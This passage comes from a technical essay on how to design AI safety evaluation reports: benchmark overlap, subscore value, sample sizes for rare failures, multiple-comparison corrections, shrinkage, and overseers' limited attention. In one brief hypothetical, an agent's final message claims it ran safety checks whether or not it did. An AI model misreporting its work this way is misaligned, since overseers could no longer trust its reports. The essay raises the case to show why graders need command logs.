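Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking that scored language models on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality (ED) of 1.66. Scores on BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from 14 fields) correlated at 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, added the most. It had the weakest correlations with the other benchmarks, and removing it changed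 the ED by 0.30.

When Sha and Zhao split the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks, the ED rose to 4.5. They had subtask scores for only 188 models, many of them well known, so the rise may partly reflect the change in models. They warn that ED always depends on which models are included, and they recommend using it to spot possible overlap, not to count abilities.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found similar overlap when it calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up swaps these figures, but the write-up's conclusion fits the order given here.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark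 would.

Subscores can have added value even when the ED is low. Sha and Zhao divide 1.66 by six and conclude that only 28% of the leaderboard's scores carry independent information. But six equally variable benchmarks would also have an ED of 1.66 if every pair correlated at 0.72. Suppose that each has a reliability of 0.95, which is plausible for long tests of very different models. By Haberman's formula, the total would then predict a model's true score on any one benchmark with a PRMSE of 0.79, against 0.95 for the benchmark itself, so all six subscores would have added value.

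Haberman's test and effective dimensionality disagree because they measure different things. A correlation of 0.72 between two benchmarks leaves about half of the variation in one unexplained by the other, and a reliable benchmark measures that half well. Effective dimensionality stays low because it gives most weight to the largest shared pattern. A designer can use it to find pairs that may be redundant, like BBH and MMLU-Pro, but should run Haberman's test before deciding that a subscore adds nothing.

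### Why factor studies disagree

Several researchers have used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between many scores. Their results differ widely.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

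Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* falls in between. One component, on which every major benchmark has a positive weight, accounts for about half of the variation in Epoch's data. A second, much smaller component separates models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. It is doubtful whether the second component is real, because its size is close to what random data of the same shape would produce. The author calls it "borderline significant".

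Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI explains that almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so a long span of release dates raises all the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) split models by period and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that specialized in reasoning. This drop could easily be due to chance, because the first group had eight models and the second had four. Krakauer adds that models, unlike human test-takers, are not independent draws from a population, since developers build each one to improve on the last.

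The choice of tasks also affects how closely scores are correlated. Scores on ten well-known benchmarks of general ability are likely to rise and fall together, while a collection of 44 tasks that includes summarization, dialogue and legal questions leaves more room for differences. Haznitrama and colleagues also built their own tests, including one in which a model has to work out which picture completes a grid of figures. Scores on that test had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The comparison covered ten models at most, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but it suggests that the single factor partly reflects which tests people usually run.

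The researchers also used different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with more variance than a single task, and aimed to explain 85% of the total variation. Their rule is more generous, because even random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen factors above that variance limit. Their eight factors stayed fairly stable when they changed the tasks and models, so the factors may still be useful descriptions. But these results don't justify citing either "one" or "eight" as the number of things that AI benchmarks measure. A designer who wants to know how much her subscores overlap has to analyse them on models like the ones her readers will judge.

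### Why a redundant subscore may still matter

If the total predicts a subscore well across hundreds of models, dropping the subscore is often a reasonable way to rank many models with less testing, but it can still change the ranking considerably. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that contributed least, the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

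A more serious flaw in the argument is that reliability, correlation and effective dimensionality describe variation across many models, whereas an overseer has to decide about one. A rare failure barely affects these statistics. In a hypothetical example, 4,576 models take two safety tests. Scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests correlate at 0.960. If one otherwise average model then scores 40 points lower on the second test than would be expected from its first score, the correlation falls only to 0.958. A designer who looked only at the correlation would still call the second test redundant, even though it revealed a failure that could justify blocking a release.

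If every model so far has handled a hazard perfectly, the subscore for that hazard doesn't vary, so it adds nothing to the effective dimensionality and cannot pass Haberman's test. But a designer who removed it for that reason would miss the first model that failed. Factor analysis also misses such failures by design. Maimon and colleagues chose a method that treats variation unique to one task as noise, which makes the factors more stable but also discards evidence of the kind of failure an overseer most needs to know about.

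Correlations between subscores can also weaken over time. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that two highly correlated tasks may test different abilities that current models happen to have together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. Either a single ability makes models better at everything, or developers are working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a total will stop predicting a subscore once a developer neglects that area. The Claude component is weak evidence for the second explanation, as its author admits. But a safety report shouldn't assume the first, because overseers need the report to identify any developer who neglects an area.

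Testers can keep running all the tests but print a redundant subscore only when a model's result differs from what the rest of the evaluation predicts.

### Checking for surprising results

The difference between an observed subscore and its predicted value is called a residual. To predict a new model's subscore from its score on the rest of the evaluation, testers fit a line to the results of earlier models. The score used for the prediction should exclude the items that make up the subscore, since a bad failure on those items would also lower the prediction. Epoch AI similarly compares models' actual benchmark scores with the scores predicted by its general index of capabilities, and finds a very good match overall.

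Suppose a model's results elsewhere predict that it will pass 96% of 100 prompts about self-harm, but it passes only 84%. At a true rate of 96%, chance gives a standard deviation of about 2 points, and earlier models' true rates typically differed from their predicted values by another 2 points or so. The combined standard deviation is about 2.8 points, so the residual of −12 points is more than four standard deviations below zero. The report should show this subscore, even if it looked redundant across earlier models. If the model had passed 92%, the residual would have been only 1.4 standard deviations below zero, which is unremarkable.

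Sinharay and colleagues warn that residuals in educational tests are usually unreliable. When two scores measure nearly the same thing, subtracting one from the other removes most of the real variation and leaves the errors. For example, if two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the difference between them (in standard units) has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, which means half of the variation in such differences is chance.

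This is a strong argument against printing a residual for every subscore and inviting readers to interpret them all. It is a weaker argument against using residuals as an alarm, because only extreme values trigger an alarm, and testers can check those by running more prompts. Testers do have to account for the number of subscores they check, because with 40 subscores, about one will fall at least two standard deviations below its prediction by chance. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce false alarms but would miss some smaller failures.

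A residual can't replace a gate. If a model is poor at everything, the total may exactly predict its dangerous result on one hazard, leaving a residual of zero. The same is true if all the earlier models shared the failure, because the line will then predict a bad score for the new model too. The overseer therefore needs gates to catch unacceptable results, as well as residuals to catch unexpected ones.

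### When more scoring rules cannot help

Designers can also create subscores without running new tests, by applying more rubrics to the same record. For example, a grader might read an AI agent's final message and score it separately for accuracy, honesty, thoroughness and caution. These scores can capture details that a single overall score would miss, but they can't recover anything the message leaves out.

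*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this limit precisely. It represents an observer by a partition, which sorts all possible situations into groups that the observer cannot tell apart. Anything the observer calculates from what it perceives must be the same for every situation in a group, because those situations produce the same perception, and the same input gives the same output.

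Suppose an agent claims in its final message that it ran the safety checks and they all passed. It might write the same message whether or not it ran them. If so, rubrics applied only to the message will give the same scores in both cases, no matter how many rubrics there are. A single rubric applied to a log of the agent's commands could be enough to tell the two cases apart.

Mahran also proves that adding an observer lets a group jointly distinguish more situations only if the new observer can tell apart some pair that all the others confuse. A designer considering a new subscore can similarly ask whether it could differ between two systems that have the same existing scores but differ in some important way. If the new subscore uses the same record as the old ones, it can add only what they overlooked in that record. Marking the record several times can average out a grader's random errors,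 but it can't add information missing from the record.

Scoring several rubrics from the same record can also distort Haberman's test. The calculation assumes that errors on different subscores are unrelated, which is reasonable when each subscore comes from its own questions. But if one automated judge marks the same message on four rubrics, a confident tone might raise all four marks. The formula would treat this shared error as a real connection between the abilities, making the total look like a better predictor than it is. To avoid this, testers can use different prompts for each rubric when they estimate the correlations, or have a different judge mark each one.

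## Matching the number of subscores to the size of the test

Dividing a test into more subscores leaves fewer items for each one, so chance affects each subscore more. This is one cause of dilution, in which each subscore becomes less informative as a report adds more of them. A designer can calculate the loss in advance and decide how many subscores the test can support.

### What 1,000, 100 and 10 prompts can show

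The earlier hypothetical test has 1,000 prompts, with 10 for each combination of 10 hazards and 10 languages. Suppose the system fails each prompt independently with probability 2%. The standard error is the typical gap between the observed and true failure rates. For a true rate *p* and *n* prompts, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Score | Prompts | Standard error | Chance of seeing no failures | 95% upper bound if there are none |
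|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 0.4 points | Almost zero | 0.3% |
| One hazard | 100 | 1.4 points | 13% | 3% |
| One combination | 10 | 4.4 points | 82% | 26% |

In the full grid, about 82 of the 100 cells would show a perfect score and the other 18 would show 90% or less. None could show the true figure of 98%, because a score based on ten prompts can only change in steps of 10 points.

The last column gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that passes every prompt. A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*. A system that fails a quarter of the time could therefore still get a perfect score on ten prompts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same kind of bound when checking an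 evaluation method for false positives. It found none among 20 components and gives an upper limit of 13.9%.

The standard error can't supply this bound. Testers usually calculate it from the observed rate and add about two standard errors on each side, but with no failures the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that such intervals are also too narrow in other cases. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend two easy replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. They also point out that even a large benchmark has this problem when it is divided into small categories. FrontierMath, for example, had about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

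### Prompts that resemble one another

Many tests contain groups of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one scenario. A system that fails one will probably fail others, so the group provides less information than ten unrelated prompts.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of templates affects scores on a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. Across random draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The usual 95% intervals stayed about as wide, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

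The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. This gives a rough effective size. In Qiu's mathematics data ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The reduction was much smaller for programming, where 40 tasks from two software projects were equivalent to about 26 chosen at random.

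Repeating the same prompt has a similar limit. It gives a more reliable result for that prompt, but it doesn't replace new prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), single answers from one model disagreed with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt for about 7.5% of prompts. A report should also state whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five answers to each. Readers can't work out how often a single answer was harmful.

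### False alarms among many subscores

Even if every prompt has the same 2% chance of failure, some subscores will look worse than others. Any given hazard has about a 5% chance of five or more failures in 100 prompts, but there is about a 41% chance that at least one of the ten hazards will have that many. In the grid, there is about an 80% chance that at least one cell will have two or more failures in ten prompts, so an overseer who looks for the worst cell will usually find one that seems alarming.

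Comparing models adds to the problem. Four models make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false difference as 26% if the six tests were independent, and about 19% in a simulation where the models answer the same questions. With ten hazards, there would be 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance.

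The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance below 5% with ten hazards, each hazard gets 0.5%. This raises the alarm threshold from five failures to seven, and the chance of any false alarm falls from 41% to 4%. But the chance of detecting a hazard with a true failure rate of 6%, three times the norm, also falls, from 72% to 39%.

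Raising the threshold hurts detection more in the grid, where it goes from two failures in ten to four. A cell with a true failure rate of 20% would then reach the threshold only 12% of the time, compared with 62% before. The grid would miss Model B, the earlier example with 20 failures in a single hazard, because those failures are spread evenly over the languages, with two in each of ten cells. The hazard subscore shows them together, as 20 failures in 100.

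The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. It limits only the expected share of alarms that are false, so a long list of alarms may well include some false ones. Testers calculate a *p*-value for each subscore, the chance of a result at least that bad if nothing is wrong. They sort the *m* values from smallest to largest, compare the *i*th value with 5% × *i*/*m*, and flag the last subscore that falls below its limit and all those before it. The gain in detection can be modest. In the simulations of yes-or-no results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this method detected a real effect 26% of the time, compared with 21% for Bonferroni.

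In safety testing, a false alarm requires some extra prompts, while a missed failure may lead to harm. Testers can therefore keep the low threshold and retest whatever it flags. Suppose they run 400 new prompts on any hazard with five or more failures, and confirm the problem if the model fails at least 15 of them. If every hazard has a true failure rate of 2%, retesting adds about 200 prompts on average, and the chance of confirming a problem that doesn't exist is under 1%. A hazard with a true rate of 6% would be flagged and confirmed 71% of the time. The report should estimate the failure rate from the new prompts alone, because the testers chose the hazard for its bad first result.

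### Moving prompts, merging categories and printing intervals

A designer who can't add more prompts can shift existing ones to the categories that matter most. If weapons got 300 of the 1,000 prompts and the other nine hazards got about 78 each, the upper bound after a perfect result would fall from 3% to 1% for weapons and rise from 3% to 3.8% for each of the others. That increase is minor if nobody would act on a difference of that size. The total would need explicit weights, however, because pooling all the prompts would count weapons almost four times as heavily as any other hazard.

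Merging categories also gives each subscore more prompts, but it brings back masking. Merging is safest when a failure in any of the merged categories would lead to the same action and the designer chooses the groups before seeing the results.

Each subscore needs a confidence interval beside it. The Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.6% to 7% after two failures in 100 prompts, and from 2% to 40% after one failure in ten. A reader who sees the second interval is less likely to treat a score of 90% as established. If an interval is still too wide, testers can follow *Don't Pass@k* (2025) and add samples until it narrows to a width chosen in advance.

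### Borrowing from other subscores

Testers can also make a subscore more precise without new prompts by combining the result for one category with results from related categories, which produces an augmented subscore. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) considered combining a subscore with the total score on educational tests, and similar methods now exist for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for results nested in categories and subcategories. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST.

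The basic method is shrinkage, which moves each subscore part of the way towards the average:

estimate = *w* × observed rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the subscore and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across hazards. If the true rates are similar or the subscore is noisy, *w* is small and the estimate stays close to the average.

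Suppose a system fails 30 of the 1,000 prompts, including 10 of the 100 about self-harm and two or three on each other hazard. The average failure rate is 3%, so *s* is about 1.7 points. If earlier models suggest that τ is 1 point, then *w* = 1 / (1 + 2.91) = 0.26. A hazard with two failures gets an estimate of 2.7%. For self-harm, the estimate is

0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 3 = 4.8%.

If the true rates vary by only about a point, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 1.7 points to 0.9. But if the system has an isolated weakness on self-harm, with a true failure rate of 10%, the augmented estimate hides more than half of it. With a maximum allowed rate of 5%, the system would fail on the observed rate but pass on the augmented one. There is also good reason to suspect a real weakness, because at a true rate of 3%, ten or more failures in 100 prompts would happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

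Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, raises the same objection for students. Shrinkage lowers high scores and raises low ones, so it is biased for an individual student even if it works well on average. The average benefit does seem real. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), there is evidence from identical late-stage drug trials that shrunken estimates for subgroups of patients can predict better than standard ones.

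Several methods are designed to borrow less when a category differs from the others. A James-Stein estimator bases the amount of shrinkage on the spread of the subscores. In the self-harm example, the subscores' squared gaps from the average add up to 56, and one version of the formula keeps 1 − 7 × 2.91/56 = 64% of each gap. The self-harm estimate then becomes 7.5%, which is still too low but no longer passes. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) notes that such estimators shrink every group by the same proportion, and reports that they often did worse than giving every small group the overall average.

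Augmented subscores suit a grid, because each cell can borrow data from others that share one of its attributes. The score for self-harm in Thai, for example, could draw on results for self-harm in other languages and for other hazards in Thai. This would help to reveal a weakness that affects a whole hazard, but if only one cell failed, its score would still be pulled towards the better scores of related cells. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how medical statisticians also restrict borrowing to clusters of similar groups, though with ten prompts per group it is hard to tell which groups are similar. A safety report that prints augmented subscores should therefore also print the raw counts, and apply any gate to those counts.

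### Borrowing across 56 exam subjects

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply borrowing to far more data. They used 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions in 56 academic subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The smallest subject had 91 questions and the median had 173. Scores in different subjects were closely related, with a median correlation of 0.92.

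Their method gives model *i* an ability θ<sub>*it*</sub> in each subject *t*. The probability that it answers question *j* correctly is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a*θ<sub>*it*</sub> + *d*)</sup>),

where *d* is how easy the question is and *a* is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then looks for abilities that fit the answers, with a penalty that grows as the abilities in each subject move away from a shared general ability. With no penalty it scores each subject separately, and with a very large one it gives a model the same ability in every subject. Xie and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing how well the results predicted answers they had held back.

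In simulations with 100 models and 18 subjects with 50 to 100 questions each, this method was substantially more accurate than scoring subjects separately. It did about as well as full pooling when the subjects were similar, and much better when they differed. The evidence for greater accuracy comes from these simulations, because nobody knows the true abilities of real models.

The MMLU results also show that full pooling would hide differences between subjects. Models ranked almost the same in professional psychology as they did overall, but the rank correlation between college mathematics and the general ranking was only 0.44. When Xie and colleagues treated all subjects as measuring one ability, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. Many of the models that fell furthest had done well on questions that no longer fitted the shared pattern, and the pooled method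 gave those questions no weight.

This method calls for caution in safety testing, because even the preferred version gave no weight to a fifth of the questions, mostly very hard ones on which success was unrelated to general ability. A rare safety failure may be equally unrelated to general ability, and a similar method could discard it. The estimated abilities are also relative to the other models in the data, 98% of which were community variants of a fairly small set of base models. An overseer can therefore use the estimates to rank models, but can't compare them with a maximum failure rate.

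### How many prompts each subscore needs

A designer can work backwards from the smallest failure rate that the overseer must detect.

1. For each critical failure, ask the overseer what rate would change her decision. Call it *p*.
2. Calculate *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p*, and round up. A system that fails at rate *p* then has a 95% chance of failing at least once. The answer is 59 prompts for a rate of 5%, 149 for 2%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.
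3. Decide how many failures a system may have and still pass. Allowing none is the cheapest rule, but it rejects many acceptable systems.
4. Multiply by the design effect if some prompts are related. Ten prompts per source with ρ = 0.1 gives 1.9, which turns 299 prompts into about 570. Results from earlier models can supply ρ. Qiu found that ten earlier systems were enough to predict the extra variation for a typical new one on the programming tasks, usually to within a few percent.
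5. If the overseer wants 95% confidence in all the subscores together, divide the 5% in step 2 by the number of subscores. With ten subscores and a rate of 1%, this raises the requirement from 299 prompts each to 528.
6. Add up the prompts. If there are too many, merge categories, accept a higher detectable rate for some of them, or pay for a larger test.

For step 3, suppose the overseer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a system that fails 5% of the time, and would be happy with one that fails 1% of the time.

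| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Without the adjustments in steps 3 to 5, a test of 1,000 independent prompts can support 16 subscores if the overseer needs to detect a failure rate of 5%, six for a rate of 2%, and three for 1%. It can't support any for 0.1%. The grid of 100 cells would be adequate only for failure rates of about 26% or more.

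Comparing two models takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test, and Kaur found that two popular sets of harmful prompts differ measurably from ordinary users' requests.

For the rarest failures, the procedure requires an impractical number of prompts. A failure rate of 0.01% would need almost 30,000 independent prompts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) typically found no failures in 2,000 answers per model. It proposes altering the model to make the failure more common, measuring the failure rate there and using the result to estimate the original rate. Kaur suggests that below some rate, evaluators should stop enlarging the benchmark, state that a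 perfect score cannot certify the category, and report what other evidence they are relying on.

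## How limited attention changes what extra subscores are worth

Like smaller samples, limited attention causes dilution. Even if every subscore were exact, an overseer with only an hour would read a smaller share of a longer list. Two simple models show how much she loses. In the first, she reads some scores and skips the rest. In the second, she can also choose how carefully to read each score.

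### A reader who opens five scores

Suppose a report contains *k* scores, one of which shows a serious failure, and the reader opens *m* of them at random. She finds the failure with probability *m*/*k*. If she opens five scores, her chance is 50% in a report with ten scores and 5% in a report with 100, even though the longer report contains more information.

More readers help, especially if they divide the work. Ten colleagues who each open five of the 100 scores at random have a 40% chance that at least one of them finds the failure. If they divide the list so that no two of them open the same score, the chance rises to 50%.

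The loss is also smaller when one fault affects several scores. In the earlier grid of hazards and languages, Model B failed on a single hazard in all ten languages. A reader who opens five of the 100 cells has a 42% chance of opening at least one from that hazard. She would see only two failures in ten prompts, though, which is weak evidence.

Flagging each failing score solves the problem as long as there are few flags. If the report flags the real failure and up to four harmless scores, the reader can open all of them. With *f* false flags, where *f* is at least four, her chance of opening the real failure is 5/(*f* + 1). That chance is 50% with nine false flags and 20% with 24.

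When a report contains many small subscores, some will be flagged by chance, so the designer has to choose a threshold with the reader's time in mind. Suppose one cell of the grid has a true failure rate of 20% and the other 99 have a rate of 2%. If the report flags every cell with at least one failure, it will flag the bad cell 89% of the time, but it will also flag about 18 others. The reader doesn't have time to open them all, so she finds the bad cell only about 24% of the time. If the report flags only cells with two or more failures, it misses the bad cell more often, but she can usually open every flagged cell, and she finds the bad one about 62% of the time.

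### Measuring attention

In practice, readers also skim. Economists study this using the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in the 2000s. It assumes that people cannot take in all the information available to them but can choose what to learn and how precisely. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory and its uses.

The usual measure of attention is the fall in the reader's uncertainty. If a normally distributed quantity has variance *V*<sub>0</sub> before she reads about it and *V*<sub>1</sub> afterwards, she has taken in

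½ ln(*V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>)

nats of information. A nat is a unit like the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Halving the standard deviation takes 0.69 nats. A reader who can take in κ nats and spends them all on one quantity therefore leaves a share e<sup>−2κ</sup> of its variance unexplained.

Suppose an evaluation has *n* independent parts, and the reader's uncertainty about each is normal with variance σ². If she reads only the total, she leaves e<sup>−2κ</sup> of its variance unexplained. If she divides her attention equally among the parts, she gives each κ/*n* nats and leaves e<sup>−2κ/*n*</sup> of its variance unexplained. When she adds up what she has learned, the same share of the total's variance remains unexplained. With ten parts and one nat of attention, that share is 82%, compared with 14% if she reads only the total. With 100 parts, it rises to 98%. To learn the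 total equally well from the parts, she would need *n* times as much attention.

The total is much less useful to a reader who cares about one part. Even if she knows the total exactly, the variance of each part is still σ²(1 − 1/*n*), which is 90% of the original when there are ten parts. The table shows how much variance remains after a reader uses one nat of attention on a report with ten parts.

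| How the reader spends one nat | Left in the total | Left in one chosen part | Left in each other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the total | 14% | 91% | 91% |
| Divides it equally among the parts | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Reads only the chosen part | 91% | 14% | 100% |

An overseer comparing two models on overall performance should read the total, and one deciding whether a model is safe enough on self-harm should read only the self-harm subscore. Spreading attention evenly across all the scores works poorly for both decisions.

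The total predicts each part better when the parts tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of the ten parts correlated at 0.72, knowing the exact total would leave only about 25% of the variance in each part unexplained. But such correlations describe results across many models, so they do little to rule out an isolated failure in the model under review.

### When a printed total saves effort

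The advantage of printing the total depends on the assumption that the reader can learn about the sum directly from a printed total, but must learn about each part separately if the report prints only subscores. If she could extract any summary from the subscores with the same attention per nat, she would learn about the sum directly, and printing it would not help her.

Maćkowiak and other economists consider a manager whose best price is a weighted sum of two unknown quantities, such as conditions at her own firm and in the wider economy. If she can learn anything she likes, she does best with a single noisy reading of the weighted sum. If she has to learn about each quantity separately, she needs two readings, and she gives more attention to the quantity that varies more or matters more to the price.

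*Choosing what to pay attention to* (Fulton, 2022) extends the unrestricted version to many unknowns and several decisions at once. In one example, a firm sells the same product in two markets. When learning takes little effort, the firm learns about both the average best price and the difference in demand between the markets. As learning takes more effort, it eventually stops learning about the difference and charges one price in both. An overseer short of time could similarly end up applying one rule to every use of a model, even if she has all the subscores.

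In Fulton's other application, the form of the available information affects which assets investors hold. In an earlier model by Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, investors could learn only about individual assets, and they held too few different ones. When Fulton lets them learn about whole portfolios, they stay diversified.

Readers of AI evaluations probably can't extract any summary they like. Adding up ten figures takes effort, and weighting them by the number of prompts takes more. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in experiments where people judge which of two colours of ball is more common. The task is much harder with 49 balls of one colour and 51 of the other than with 10 and 90, although the answer contains the same amount of information. They point out that the standard cost would fit better if someone who knew the answer could tell the person. Similarly, printing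 the total in an evaluation saves readers who need it from adding up the subscores themselves.

### The subscores that a careful reader skips

A reader who divides her attention well gives some subscores none at all. In the version with separate readings, Maćkowiak and colleagues give the share of a part's variance that she chooses to remove as

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2*ra*²σ²)),

where λ is the cost of a nat, *r* is how much is at stake, *a* is the weight of that part in her decision and σ² is her uncertainty about it. If *a*²σ² is small enough, ξ is zero and she skips the part.

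This is risky when a dangerous failure has never happened before. Suppose past models' results had a standard deviation of 4 points on each of nine hazards but only 1 point on the tenth, weapons, because every model handled it well. If a point on each hazard counts the same in her decision, she should use her first 12.5 nats on the other nine and start reading about weapons only after her uncertainty about each of those has fallen to 1 point. Weapons would get an equal share from the start only if a point there counted four times as much. Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that the theory explains why policymakers prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics.

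The order in which an overseer reads subscores also matters, because she may have to stop early. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) studies a person who wants to learn a weighted sum but has only separate sources on its parts. Under fairly weak conditions, the best plan is to start with the most informative source, add others at fixed times, and eventually divide attention among all of them in constant proportions.

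For example, suppose two independent subscores count equally, and the reader's uncertainty about them has variances of 4 and 1. If one unit of attention gives a reading with an error variance of 1, she should give the first 0.75 units entirely to the first subscore. That reduces its variance to 1/(1/4 + 0.75) = 1, and she should then divide her attention equally. If she has to stop before that point, she will have learned nothing about the second subscore.

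In the model of Liang and colleagues, the overseer's plan for dividing her attention doesn't depend on what she finds along the way. The model assumes normal distributions, so a surprising reading moves her estimate more than an expected one would but leaves her equally uncertain. A real overseer who sees an alarming result, however, will probably want to read more about it immediately.

### Reporting only the exceptions

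So far, the reader has wanted to know the size of each score, but many safety decisions require less information. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that in a simple choice between two options, the reader should learn only which is better, and any effort to learn how much better is wasted.

Suppose a report has ten gates, there is a 90% chance that a model passes them all, and each gate has a 1% chance of being the only one it fails. The average information in a sentence that names the failed gate, or states that there is none, is

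−0.9 ln 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.56 nats.

A reader who can absorb only one nat could take that in completely, whereas learning each of the ten scores with a mean squared error of 14% of its variance would take ten nats. With 100 gates and the same 10% chance of a single failure, the information needed to learn which gate failed, if any, rises to only 0.79 nats. Extra subscores therefore demand little more of the reader's attention if the report names only the failures, so that the reader doesn't have to search for them.

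This works only if the list of failures is short and reliable. In the grid where every cell has a true failure rate of 2%, taking in a full list of the cells with any failures would require about 48 nats, while a list of those with two or more would require about eight. The verdict alone won't always be enough, because an overseer who can restrict a model or order more tests also needs to know how badly the model failed.

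### Why a helpful writer might hold something back

A report can reduce the reader's effort by adding a total or a list of exceptions. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask in *Attention Management* whether a writer who wants the reader to make good decisions should ever go further and withhold information.

Withholding information can help only if the writer and reader value attention differently. If the writer cared about the reader's effort exactly as much as the reader does, they would have the same goal, so the reader would read a full report in the way that was best for both of them. Removing information could then only limit the reader's options. Lipnowski and colleagues assume that the writer cares only about the quality of the decision. That assumption suits a report written to protect the public, since the public bears the harm from a bad decision while the overseer does the reading.

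For withholding information to help, there must also be more than two possible states of the world. If a model is either safe or unsafe, information can only help the reader tell which, so withholding some of it just limits what she can learn. With three or more states, she can choose which differences to learn about, and she may pick one that takes little effort over one that would improve her decision more. The writer can then do better by removing the easy option. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full disclosure is best for every possible decision only when there are two states.

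They mention a related model of courts, by Lester, Persico and Visschers, in which jurors choose which pieces of evidence to examine. In that model, a judge can reduce sentencing errors by excluding some of the evidence.

### An example with three states

In a later paper, Lipnowski and colleagues solve a three-state case, described as a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The same mathematics applies to an overseer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one (−1), unchanged (0) or better (1). Suppose the three states are equally likely. The overseer tightens or loosens the limits on the model by an amount *a* between −1 and 1, and her loss is the squared difference between *a* and the true state.

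Her reading effort is *c* times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in the three probabilities. Two messages are worth telling apart only if the squared difference between the actions they lead to is at least *c* times the squared distance between the beliefs they produce.

1. "Worse" and "better" lead to actions 2 apart, so the squared difference is 4. The squared distance between the beliefs is 2. Telling them apart is worthwhile if *c* is at most 2.
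2. "Unchanged" and "better" lead to actions only 1 apart, but the squared distance between the beliefs is still 2. Telling them apart is worthwhile only if *c* is at most ½.

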